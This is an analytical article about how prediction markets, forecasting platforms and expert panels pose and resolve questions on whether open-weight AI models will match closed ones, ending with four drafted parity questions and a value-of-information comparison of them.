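Polymarket's 2026 questions mostly ask about nationality or companies instead of openness. In Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, a copy of one of these questions, a tie for the highest score was enough for "yes". Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* requires a strictly higher score than every other model.

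Both questions cover any moment before the deadline, which makes "yes" more likely than if they covered only the final day. The lead can change quickly. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st.

In Polymarket's larger markets, traders bet on which company will rank first at noon Eastern time on a particular day. The rules for the end of 2026, as copied by Struct, use the rank column, then break ties by score, including hidden decimals, and then by company name in alphabetical order. Alibaba would therefore win an exact tie with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. DeepSeek would beat Google and OpenAI but lose to Anthropic, and Z.ai would lose to all three.

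Kalshi's own documents contain different rules. The *TOPMODEL* contract names a single model, and Kalshi checks the table at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Kalshi orders models by Rank (UB) and breaks ties by Arena score, then number of votes, then earlier release date. The rank step can't change which model comes first, because no model can be clearly better than the one with the highest score.

Contracts that name models have a different drawback, since a model that none of them names can win. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but all three of Kalshi's contracts paid nothing because none named the winning model. Kalshi's contracts could also all pay nothing if a new open-weight model took first place.

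Rank matters much more in Kalshi's *TOPAI* contract, which pays if an organisation has the top-ranked model on any day before a deadline. The contract uses Rank (UB) and doesn't count ties, so the model has to be clearly better than every other model. Read literally, the rule also disqualifies a company whose own two best models tie for first.

### Betting on the size of the gap

In November 2024, Kalshi created a contract on the difference between the highest Arena scores of OpenAI and Google. Traders could bet on whether the difference would be above, below or between chosen numbers of points.

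The same format would suit questions about the gap between open-weight and closed models, because its prices would be useful even when parity was unlikely. If contracts on the closed lead being above 0, 20 and 40 points cost 95, 60 and 15 cents, traders would be giving a 5% chance to parity or an open-weight lead, 35% to a closed lead of up to 20 points, 45% to one of 20 to 40, and 15% to anything larger. A fall in the price of the 20-point contract from 60 to 40 cents would show that traders expected a smaller gap, while the price of a contract on first place might hardly move.

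Kalshi's wording doesn't specify which company's score to subtract from the other's, and it allows only thresholds of 0 or higher. A version for open and closed models should define the gap as the best closed score minus the best open-weight score and allow negative values. It should also define "open-weight". The licence column in Arena's table would settle most cases.

### One tie, seven results

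Suppose Google's best model and a new open-weight model from Moonshot both score exactly 1,540, and Arena ranks both first. Each score has a margin of error of seven points, Google's model has more votes, and every other model is far behind. The table shows the outcome under each rule, ignoring the different deadlines, and what would change if Moonshot's model scored 1,541.

| Rule | Exact tie | Moonshot ahead by one point |
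|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: open-source model in the top three | Yes | Yes |
| Polymarket: Chinese model first, ties count | Yes | Yes |
| Polymarket: Chinese company strictly first | No | Yes |
| Polymarket: top company | Google, by alphabetical order | Moonshot |
| Kalshi: top named model | Google's model, by votes | Moonshot's model |
| Kalshi: organisation alone in first place | Neither | Neither |
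| Kalshi's score difference, as closed minus open-weight | 0 points | −1 point |

An exact tie is parity by definition, but it would show up only under the first two rules and in the score difference. To satisfy the contract on an organisation alone in first place, Moonshot would have to lead by more than 14 points, so that the two ranges no longer overlapped.

In practice, most ties would result from rounding. If Moonshot's model had 1,540.3 points and Google's had 1,539.8, the table would show 1,540 for both. Polymarket's company market would resolve to Moonshot because its rules include the hidden decimals. Kalshi's rules don't mention decimals, so its contract could be decided by votes and resolve to Google. The question that requires a strictly higher score refers only to the score column, so traders could reasonably disagree about how it should resolve.

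### What the prices can show

In mid-May 2026, Orrery's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* stood at 2 cents, and its stricter question, *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, stood at 8 cents. Both prices work out to roughly one percentage point for each month remaining. Taken at face value, these prices suggest that traders thought a Chinese lead unlikely and did not expect the monthly chance to rise much later in the year.

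There was too little trading to put much weight on that. Nobody had traded either question in the previous 24 hours. These are the total amounts traded on several Polymarket questions, at the latest count available for each:

| Question | Total traded |
|---|---|
| Top company, end of December 2025 | $36.3 million |
| Top company, end of October 2026 | $4.2 million |
| Chinese model first by 30 June 2026 | $250,000 |
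| Open-source model in the top three in 2025 | $48,000 |
| Chinese company strictly first by 31 December 2026 | $25,000 |

Prices in small markets can be inconsistent with each other. In May, a copy of Polymarket's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model by December 31?* showed a 15% chance for ByteDance alone, almost twice the price for all Chinese companies together in the strict question. Different rules explain some of this gap, because the Polymarket question used rank and the strict question required a strictly higher score. But Alibaba's 9% came from a market in which nobody had traded, so it was only an offer that no one had accepted.

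The people who know most may also be unable to trade. Arena gives developers their private results before a model's release, but the Kalshi rules shown in Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* ban trading by anyone with inside information about the leaderboard. If insiders obey, the price won't reflect a strong private result until it becomes public.

Converting a price for Chinese models into one for open-weight models takes another step. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max would count as Chinese although its weights are private, while an open-weight model from Meta would not. The calculation is:

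P(open-weight first) = P(Chinese first) × P(open-weight, if Chinese first) + P(non-Chinese open-weight first)

With the May price of 8%, a 60% chance that a leading Chinese model would have public weights, and a 1% chance for all other open-weight models, the result is about 6%. The 60% and 1% figures are assumptions that do not come from any market.

A model also can't affect the result until Arena lists it. By 26 October, Arena had recorded adding Kimi K3.1 Pro to its agent and web-development leaderboards, but not to its text leaderboard.

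Even a heavily traded, well-worded market that settles on Arena rankings would mainly forecast what voters will prefer. Kalshi's contract on Claude Opus 4.6 paid out at the end of May 2026, so that model was still first on Arena. GPT-5.5 had been listed there for a month and had scored well ahead of Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests. An open-weight model could likewise rank first on Arena while remaining months behind the best closed models on harder work, or match them on that work without ever ranking first.

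## Questions on forecasting platforms and in expert panels

Forecasting platforms that don't handle real money can ask about parity more directly than Polymarket and Kalshi do. A moderator or the question's author can weigh several sources to resolve a question, instead of reading one line of a leaderboard at a set hour. But someone has to interpret the question's terms, sometimes years later, and the most direct question, on Metaculus, broke down about halfway through its planned duration.

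### A frontier model on 1 January

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked forecasters for the chance that such a model would exist at the start of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The question opened on 10 October 2023, was due to close at the end of 2027, and drew 126 forecasters. It resolved "no" for 2024 and "yes" for 2025. By 21 October 2025 Metaculus had annulled the 2026 part and closed the whole group, so it presumably annulled the 2028 part too.

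At least one author, Will Aldred, was not a beginner. He had the job of turning a list of AI questions from the research group Arb into ones that Metaculus forecasters could answer.

Archived copies of the question contain neither its full resolution criteria nor the moderators' reasons, so any explanation of the annulment is an inference. Metaculus annulled the question for 2026 at least ten weeks before 1 January 2026, so the reason can't have been difficulty classifying the models available on that date. The question's terms must have become unusable, perhaps because a benchmark had reached its ceiling or a leaderboard had stopped updating.

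The "yes" for 2025 is odd as well. The question covered only New Year's Day, and on that day in 2025 the best open-weight model was almost ten points behind the best closed one on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1, which closed most of that gap, came out 19 days later. "Frontier" must therefore have meant something looser than parity on a broad scale. A "yes" would have been more natural for August 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B was within about a point of the best closed model.

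Forecasters did not expect the result. In December 2024, 80 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* gave a 15% chance for 2025, 25% for 2026 and 30% for 2028. Under the Brier score, which squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, lower is better. A 15% forecast for something that happens scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. Events with a 15% chance happen about one time in seven, so a single miss doesn't show that the forecasters were bad at this.

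It is still strange that forecasters were so far off with a few weeks to go, when nearly all the relevant models were already public. DeepSeek V3's release in late December may have surprised them, or they may have read the criteria more strictly than the moderators did, in which case their mistake was about the wording rather than AI.

Metaculus also used the question in a conditional pair, conditioned on whether an AI won a coding contest. In *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024*, 18 forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model at 20% whether or not an AI won, so they evidently saw no connection. No AI won, so Metaculus annulled the branch that assumed a win, this time by design, and resolved the other "yes".

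### Carlini's two release dates

Anyone can write a question on Manifold, and people bet on it with play money. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* copies a question from a 2024 list by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. One version is about 2027 and another is about 2030. In both, people bet on the backward-looking gap on release day.

A closed model counts from the day a broad audience can use it, and an open-weight model from the day people can download it. These are good rules because they settle in advance that Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview doesn't count, that the public launch of Fable 5 does, and that Kimi K3 counts from the publication of its weights.

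The rule for a match is less careful. Carlini counts the delay from the first closed model that matched the open-weight one, but defines "matched" in reverse, as the open-weight model scoring at least as high as the closed one. When the open-weight score falls between those of two closed models, the counting rule points to the later model and the definition to the earlier one, which can change the delay by months.

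The market is supposed to use scores averaged over "a diverse range of benchmarks", but its rules don't specify which ones. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on the Artificial Analysis Index and more than four months behind on the ECI, so whether it falls within the market's two-month threshold depends on the benchmarks chosen.

These were the prices in one copy of each market:

| Delay longer than | In 2027 (2 traders) | In 2030 (5 traders) |
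|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 82% | 85% |
| 2 months | 72% | 81% |
| 6 months | 50% | 76% |
| 12 months | 26% | 70% |
| 24 months | 6% | 62% |
| 48 months | 2% | 6% |
| Expected delay | 9.3 months | 21.6 months |

The median delay for 2027 is six months. The mean is longer because a few very long delays pull it up. This mean delay is more than twice the four months Epoch AI measured for early 2026.

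The 2030 prices are stranger, because subtracting neighbouring rows gives a 56% chance of a delay between two and four years but only 8% for one between one and two years. Such a jump is hard to explain by any view about AI, but with five traders, one person's bet could have caused it. Fewer than 300 units of play money had changed hands in either market, and Manifold offers each new user 1,000.

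A commenter called a delay of more than 24 months "almost mathematically impossible". That is now correct for 2027, at least on the ECI. Any new open-weight leader has to beat Kimi K3, which already roughly matches closed models from February 2026. Even one released on 31 December 2027 would be at most 23 months behind, so the 6% should be close to zero.

A worse problem is that the question would miss the clearest kind of divergence, in which open-weight models stop improving while closed ones continue. If nobody ever published a better open-weight model than K3, K3 would remain the best one and its delay would stay at about five months, however far closed models moved ahead.

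### Seven points on GPQA Diamond

Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* uses the score gap instead of dates. It resolves "yes" if, at the end of 2026, the best open-weight model is at most 7% below the best model of any kind on these science questions. The 7% means percentage points, as the question's example shows. It gives the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (59.4) and Llama 3.1 405B (51.1) as 8.3%, whereas the relative difference would be 14%.

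This Manifold market originally covered the full GPQA benchmark, not its Diamond subset. In September 2024 its title was *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA*. The author later asked several users whether they minded the change, and one replied that they didn't, but anyone who had bet before the change ended up with a bet on a different test.

Commenters measured the gap once at 4.2 points and once at 11.1, when Grok 4 led and Kimi K2 was the best open-weight model. The market had eight traders and a price of 49%. That price was reasonable while scores were in the middle of the range, but a small gap becomes easier to achieve as scores rise. An open-weight model that scores 93% would settle the question whatever closed models score, because none could beat it by more than seven points.

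Open-weight models had nearly matched closed ones by the summer of 2026. In CAISI's July results, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and the closed GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. The question would have resolved "no" only if a closed model had scored above 98.4%, 7 points more than GLM-5.2.

| | Best closed | Best open-weight | Gap in points | Ratio of odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the question opened | 59.4 | 51.1 | 8.3 | 1.4 | No |
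| CAISI, July 2026 | 95.5 | 91.4 | 4.1 | 2.0 | Yes |

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. By that measure the closed model's lead grew, since GPT-5.5 made about half as many mistakes as GLM-5.2, yet the answer changed from "no" to "yes". If the odds ratio had stayed at 1.4, the gap would have shrunk to 2.3 points because both scores were near the maximum. The two rows come from different testers, so the exact ratios are somewhat uncertain, but the ceiling effect doesn't depend on them.

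One trader foresaw this and suggested asking about average performance on "leading benchmarks". The author replied that the phrase was too ambiguous and that a Metaculus question had influenced their wish for something concrete. If that was the question about frontier models, its definition probably relied on benchmark scores too, which would fit the guess that it was annulled because a test was no longer useful.

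### What counts as a match

Manifold's market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI* had a probability of 75% for 2030, with 16 traders. Its premise that open-weight models are a year or more behind comes from the blogger Scott Alexander's writing about the scenario *AI 2027*.

A commenter called moozooh objected that open-weight models can't "remain" a year behind, because they had been no more than about eight months behind since mid-2023. The evidence was a series of matched pairs. Other people have matched the same open-weight models with different closed ones:

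| Open-weight model | Closed model | Who pairs them | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 | moozooh | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Cloutier and colleagues | About 17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | Carlini | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 Turbo | moozooh | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview | moozooh | About 4.5 |

(Carlini describes the GPT-4 delay as 24 months, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.)

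The disagreement is about how closely an open-weight model must match a closed one to count as having caught up. moozooh considers Llama 2 70B "roughly on par" with GPT-3.5. Cloutier and colleagues found it far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found no open-weight model that was clearly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo until a year later. An honest judge in July 2024 could therefore have put open-weight models either eight or 17 months behind, and the market has no rule for choosing between the two.

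Another commenter, mitchellreynolds, read the one-year figure as a rough indication that the two sides weren't trading places every other month, and pointed out that closed developers use their models internally for months before release. moozooh answered that nobody knows how long Chinese developers hold their models before release either, though probably not as long.

Counting unreleased models would lengthen the lag, but perhaps not by enough. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind, one of the larger estimates for 2026. If a closed developer holds its model for 114 days, as Cloutier and colleagues estimate for Mythos, and DeepSeek holds its own for two weeks, the lag grows to a little over 11 months. A price of 75% therefore makes sense only if traders expect the gap to widen by 2030, or expect whoever settles the market to share Alexander's premise.

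mitchellreynolds proposed asking whether the best open-weight model would surpass the best closed one. That would remove the argument about months, but the question would still need a test and a date.

### Forecasts of an open-weight lead

In December 2024, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open opened *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2024), a question about the Arena rankings on 14 November 2025. It used Arena's Rank (UB) column, with ties broken by score and then by number of votes.

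After Arena redesigned its site in May 2025, Good Judgment Open had to add a note that the "Text Arena" table would decide the answer. It didn't specify whether to use the ranking with or without style control. Google won clearly enough that the choice didn't matter, but a question about third place would have been ambiguous, because style control moved a DeepSeek model from third to sixth that June.

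The final crowd forecast was 93% for Google, 1% for Meta, and 0% for "another organization", the only option that covered DeepSeek and Alibaba. The 67 forecasters were right, but their forecast is little evidence of the size of the gap between open and closed models, since they could have expected an open-weight model to finish just behind the winner or far behind it.

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-generated research and forecasts, has tackled the lead itself. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be first on a major aggregate leaderboard for at least a quarter of the days in 2027. A tied day counts as half. The estimate has two steps:

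P(first for a quarter of the year) = P(first at some point) × P(holds on long enough, if first)

FutureSearch gives the first step a probability of 35 to 45%, which implies 29 to 37% for the second. It doubts the second because models usually lead only briefly, for a median of about seven weeks. A quarter of the year is 91 days, so an open-weight model would need to lead for roughly twice the median.

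Separating the two steps is more useful than giving only the headline figure of 13%. FutureSearch considers a short open-weight lead nearly as likely as not, but someone who sees only the 13% might conclude that any lead is improbable.

The forecast was made before Kimi K3, when the best open-weight model was nine points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis Index. By October, K3.1 Pro was three points behind on a revised version of the index, so the chance of a brief open-weight lead there has probably risen. The wording doesn't make clear whether that index decides the question. FutureSearch uses it as the main reference and checks it against Arena, where it found that the best model explicitly listed as open-weight ranked about 27th. An open-weight lead in 2027 looks much less likely on the ECI.

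Sentinel, a group of forecasters that monitors global risks, has forecast when open-source and Chinese models will reach fixed levels of ability. In April 2026, its forecasters' average estimate for when an open-source model would match the abilities of Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. They later gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the ECI by March 2027.

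A reader asked whether the forecasters had become more pessimistic. Someone replied that the two forecasts were consistent, and they may well be. An average date in December and a 73% chance by March are different kinds of answer. The questions also differ, because a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max could satisfy the second but not the first.

The second question has a precise threshold, but models' scores can change when Epoch AI refits its scale. By September, a refit had brought Kimi K3 closer to 160 without a new model. It had also raised Fable 5, whose level the threshold was meant to represent, above 162. A Chinese model could now pass 160 and still be weaker than Fable 5.

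### What the expert panel asks

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a three-year survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. LEAP does not appear to have included a question directly about the gap between open-weight and closed models. The highlights in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from late 2025, cover coding ability, hiring, company valuations and data centres. A wave published in February 2026 included a question on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting.

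Some of its questions concern the leading indicators. The median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters said 86 and the public 83. These are worldwide totals, so they can't show whether open-weight developers will get a larger share.

LEAP's record on benchmarks is a reason for caution about expert forecasts on any question with a fixed target. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts who underestimate progress that badly will also predict too late a date for open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier. Their forecasts of the gap between open and closed models might be better, because underestimating both equally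 leaves the difference about right.

The test was also small. A reader pointed out that it had 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The rise that experts forecast over four years was therefore about three problems.

Reporting a survey's results requires as much care as wording its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers objected to how it had presented a question about what other people would judge to be true, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary of the February wave left out nuance from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in how such results look.

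### Faults that recur

Smaller questions on the same platforms have failed in ways that writers could have anticipated:

- **The frontier has no definition.** In November 2025 the author of a market on the state-of-the-art AI on Manifold couldn't decide whether to rely on Epoch AI's own tests, which gave models weaker supporting software, or on the highest score anyone had reported. The fallback was to have an uninvolved person guess which model was best. "Win" is even worse. Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)* was to depend on output, use and prestige. Its author considered settling it at 25%, by taking open models' 30% share of text generated on OpenRouter and deducting five points for lower prestige, but finally chose 7%.
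- **The source disappears or never reports.** Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* listed three benchmarks. Meta didn't publish a score on one of them, HellaSwag, because the questions might have leaked into the training data. The author dropped it, took Llama's higher Arena score into account, and resolved the market "yes".
- **The test is saturated, contaminated or too easy.** Manifold's *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024* set a target of 86.4%. A commenter noted that a model with 13 billion parameters had already achieved it, apparently by training on the answers. Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5*, at 86% with 14 traders, asks for a better result in just one major benchmark category. In CAISI's tests DeepSeek V4 Pro beat the newer Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics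 benchmarks and was still eight months behind overall.
- **The licence rule is unclear.** The MMLU market's commenters also asked whether stolen weights would count, or weights released only for research. On another Manifold market the author had to explain, after trading had begun, that models with widely available proprietary licences, such as Llama, would probably count as open source.
- **Too few people forecast.** Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* avoids the licence problem by asking when the public will be able to download a model trained with a given multiple of GPT-4's compute. It had seven forecasters. More traders help only if the terms are clear, though. The market on whether open-source AI would "win" had 118.

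## Which signs and questions would be most informative

A forecasting question with clear rules and a reliable source is still useless for predicting parity if neither answer would change anyone's forecast. An informative sign would change the forecast a lot and has a fair chance of appearing.

### How far a sign should move a forecast

Take an invented example. A forecaster gives parity by the end of 2027 a 30% chance. A certain sign has a 60% chance of appearing if parity is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new forecast once the sign appears:

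P(parity, given the sign) = P(sign, given parity) × P(parity) ÷ P(sign)

In 100 such cases, parity would follow in 30. The sign would appear in 18 of those 30 and in 14 of the other 70. Parity would therefore follow in 18 of the 32 cases with the sign (56%) and in 12 of the 68 without it (18%).

The value of information is the change to expect before knowing the answer, averaged over both outcomes. Here there is a 32% chance of a 26-point rise and a 68% chance of a 12-point fall, for an expected change of about 17 points. Compare that with a much rarer sign, also invented, that is ten times as likely if parity is coming as if it isn't:

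| | Common sign | Rare sign |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if parity is coming | 60% | 5% |
| Chance of the sign if it isn't | 20% | 0.5% |
| Forecast if the sign appears | 56% | 81% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 18% | 29% |
| Expected change | 17 points | 2 points |
| Share of uncertainty removed | 12% | 2% |

The rare sign would be much bigger news, but it will probably never appear, and its absence means almost nothing.

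The last row uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50% forecast and 0 for a certain one:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The value of information in bits is the entropy of the current forecast minus the average entropy after the answer is known. For the common sign, that is 0.88 − 0.77 = 0.11 bits, or 12% of the original uncertainty. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same questions can rank differently in points and in bits.

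### Ranking questions by what they would change

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute applied this idea to AI. Their main question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and asked each for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their forecast. A separate team turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

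Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. They spent about a minute on each question in a first round, then about 20 minutes on each one that remained. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

Nine of the 13 interview questions in the final comparison were more informative than all ten popular ones. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding badly, reduced uncertainty by 6.3% on average, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

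The comparison favoured the interview questions because McCaslin and colleagues picked most of them for doing well in the first round, with the same superforecasters, but picked the others for popularity. The first round was also unreliable, since it eliminated the question that eventually came top. With so few people, one unusual answer could decide a ranking, and some forecasters gave conditional probabilities that contradicted their other answers.

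People also disagree about which questions matter. A handful of experts who were worried about AI rated a question about the absence of safely aligned advanced AI by 2070 at 14.7%, while the superforecasters, who were all sceptical of the risk, rated it at 0.4%. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues more broadly that people who disagree often see the world differently, so asking them all the same conditional questions can miss the source of their disagreement. For example, someone who thinks compute determines capability would learn much more from news of a giant open-weight training run than someone who thinks distillation can replace most of that compute.

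The method is also expensive, though automation may lower the cost. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and resolve them several months later. Writing informative questions is harder. Dai and colleagues had eight language models propose intermediate questions for 293 Polymarket questions, then measured how much the market price changed around the time each one was answered. Only three models did significantly better than picking a moment at random.

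One example shows how much a question's wording matters. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, one model generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests moved the market's forecast of the jewels' return by 0.135 bits. The charges four days later moved it by 0.002 bits, because traders had already reacted. The same could happen with a question about open weights if the developer publishes the model's scores two weeks before the question resolves.

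### Rules for four questions on parity

Metaculus suggests asking several specific questions about a topic that is too vague to settle with one. The four drafted below cover compute, copying, release practice and the measured gap. All four resolve before the end of 2027, so their answers could still change a forecast of whether open-weight models will match closed ones on the ECI on 31 December that year.

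These definitions apply to all four questions. A model is open-weight once anyone can download its full weights with the developer's permission, under any licence. Weights that have been stolen or only promised don't count. A closed model counts once the general public can use it, even if the developer later withdraws it. It doesn't count while access is limited to staff or selected organisations. Each deadline is midnight UTC at the end of the stated day.

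### Compute

> **Will a new open-weight model released between 1 January and 30 June 2027 have used at least 1e26 FLOP of training compute?**
>
> The question resolves on the developer's own figure or, if there isn't one, on Epoch AI's estimate on 30 September 2027, whatever its confidence label. If Epoch AI has no estimate, training compute is taken to be six times the published active parameters times the training tokens. If those numbers are missing too, the platform's administrators consult other AI research groups. Compute spent on any model that the public could use before 2027 doesn't count towards the total. Models whose weights are still unpublished on 30 June don't count.

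The order of the first two sources comes from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), which covers training runs of 1e27 FLOP. The extra fallbacks are necessary because Epoch AI doesn't estimate compute for every model, and its May table had no figure for GLM-5 or Kimi K2.6.

The rule about older models prevents a misleading Yes. In August 2025, Elon Musk said xAI would release Grok 3 as open source in about six months, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. He confirmed the plan in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026). Training Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5e26 FLOP, so without the rule, publishing its weights in 2027 would resolve the question Yes with a two-year-old model. *Best practices for question writing* lists such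 "trivial pathways" among the common ways a question can miss the uncertainty it was meant to capture.

Training an open-weight model with 1e26 FLOP would take about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro did, or roughly 52,000 H800 chips for 90 days. Such a run would show that an open-weight developer can get and use that many chips, or the equivalent. It wouldn't show that open-weight developers have as much compute as closed ones, which passed this level in early 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above that level by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

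A No answer should lower the forecast only a little, because open-weight developers have often progressed by using compute more efficiently. This is probably the least informative of the four questions, although news about chip purchases could change the forecast for this question months before the model appears.

### Time to copy

> **Will an open-weight model available by 23 January 2027 match GPT-5.5 on PortBench?**
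>
> This question resolves on results that CAISI publishes by 30 June 2027. The target is 78.0, or CAISI's new score for GPT-5.5 if it revises the test. Scores that are equal to one decimal place count as a match, whatever the margin of error. Unreleased models don't count, and CAISI must have tested the downloadable version. If CAISI publishes no PortBench score for an open-weight model released after 1 October 2026, the question resolves on the semi-private questions of ARC-AGI-2 instead. The target is then the best GPT-5.5 result scored by that test's organisers. If the organisers have no such results, the platform annuls the question.

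The deadline is nine months after GPT-5.5's release. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private benchmarks in spring 2026, so either answer is plausible. A two-year deadline would make a Yes much more likely and much less informative.

The best open-weight PortBench score in CAISI's July results was 43.8, so a Yes would require a large jump on a test that developers can't download. A Yes should raise the parity forecast substantially. It wouldn't show whether the developer had worked out the methods itself or relied on distillation, but either would narrow the gap.

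A No would be weaker evidence, because the lag could be ten months or two years. When a closed developer introduces a clearly new technique, someone could reuse these rules with the new model's name, release date and score on a suitable private test. A private test avoids the contamination that spoiled earlier questions about public benchmarks.

### Release practice

> **On 30 June 2027, will at least three of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published the weights of their most capable model?**
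>
> A company's most capable model is the one with the highest ECI on that day among those the public could use by 31 May 2027. Previews for selected customers don't count. If several models tie, published weights for one of them are enough. If Epoch AI no longer publishes the ECI, the Artificial Analysis Index replaces it. If neither is available, the platform annuls the question.

Judging by their latest flagships, three of the four developers would have passed in early December 2026, and Alibaba would have failed. A Yes would therefore mean little had changed and should raise the forecast only slightly. The forecast should move more, downward, after a No, because another of the main open-weight developers would have started keeping its best model closed.

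Under Bayes' rule, the less likely answer to a question must move the forecast more. The possible rise and fall, each multiplied by its probability, must cancel out, or the forecaster should already have changed the forecast. If Yes has an 80% chance and would add three points to the forecast, No must subtract 12.

The one-month allowance covers the usual two-week wait for weights. The question covers only each company's best model, so small open-weight releases can't produce a Yes. The drawback is that the list of companies is fixed, so Tencent or Meta could take the open-weight lead without affecting the answer.

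### The measured gap

> **Will the average ECI score gap in the first half of 2027 be at most half the average for 1 January to 28 May 2026?**
>
> Both averages come from the table Epoch AI has online on 31 July 2027. Each day's gap is the best closed score minus the best open-weight score, even if the result is negative. An open-weight model counts from the day anyone can download it, and a closed model from the day anyone can use it. If the ECI is unavailable, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index replaces it for both periods. If that is unavailable too, the platform annuls the question.

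The gap averaged eight points in early 2026, so a Yes would require a gap of about four points on the same scale. Averaging matters because the gap "resets every release cycle" (Mozilla, *The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Mozilla put the gap at five points on 1 September. About two weeks later, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which would have widened the gap to almost nine points if Kimi K3's score hadn't changed.

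Taking both averages from the same table guards against revisions to the index. The question also compares published scores directly, so it avoids Epoch AI's lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up.

If the answer is Yes, open-weight models would be about three and a half months behind at the closed frontier's recent pace. One strong open-weight release late in the year could bring parity if closed developers released nothing better first. If the average stayed near 8 points, parity by 31 December would be very unlikely. This question should be the most informative of the four but give the least warning, because it measures almost the same thing as the final outcome.

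A platform could also ask forecasters to predict the average itself. The yes/no version would resolve No whether the average was 4.1 points or 12, but forecasters who give a range of values can distinguish between the two. For either format, the question's author should supply a spreadsheet, because Metaculus generally rejects questions that take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

### Signs that overlap

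Suppose two signs are each as strong as the common one in the first example. If they are independent once the outcome is known, seeing the first raises the forecast from 30% to 56%, and seeing the second raises it to 79%. If the second only repeats the first, the forecast should stay at 56%. If they partly overlap, so that the second follows the first 90% of the time when parity is coming and 75% of the time when it isn't, seeing the second raises the forecast only to 61%.

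The four questions overlap, because one very large Moonshot model released in January could settle the compute question, match GPT-5.5 on PortBench and narrow the ECI gap. A forecaster who counted those results as three independent pieces of evidence that open models are catching up would become far too confident.

McCaslin and colleagues dealt with overlap by asking superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions. For each combination, forecasters gave the probability that it would occur and the probability of the final outcome if it did. This is a lot of work, but it would suit a small panel studying parity.

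A public platform could start with conditional pairs, as Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) does for extinction risk. For each of the four questions, forecasters would estimate the chance of parity at the end of 2027 if the answer is yes and if it is no. The forecasts would show how informative people expect each question to be, but not how much the questions overlap.

### Precise questions can miss the point

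The compute question has a precise threshold because outsiders can check it. The ratio between open-weight and closed compute matters more, but closed developers rarely publish their figures. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as computing power grows. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

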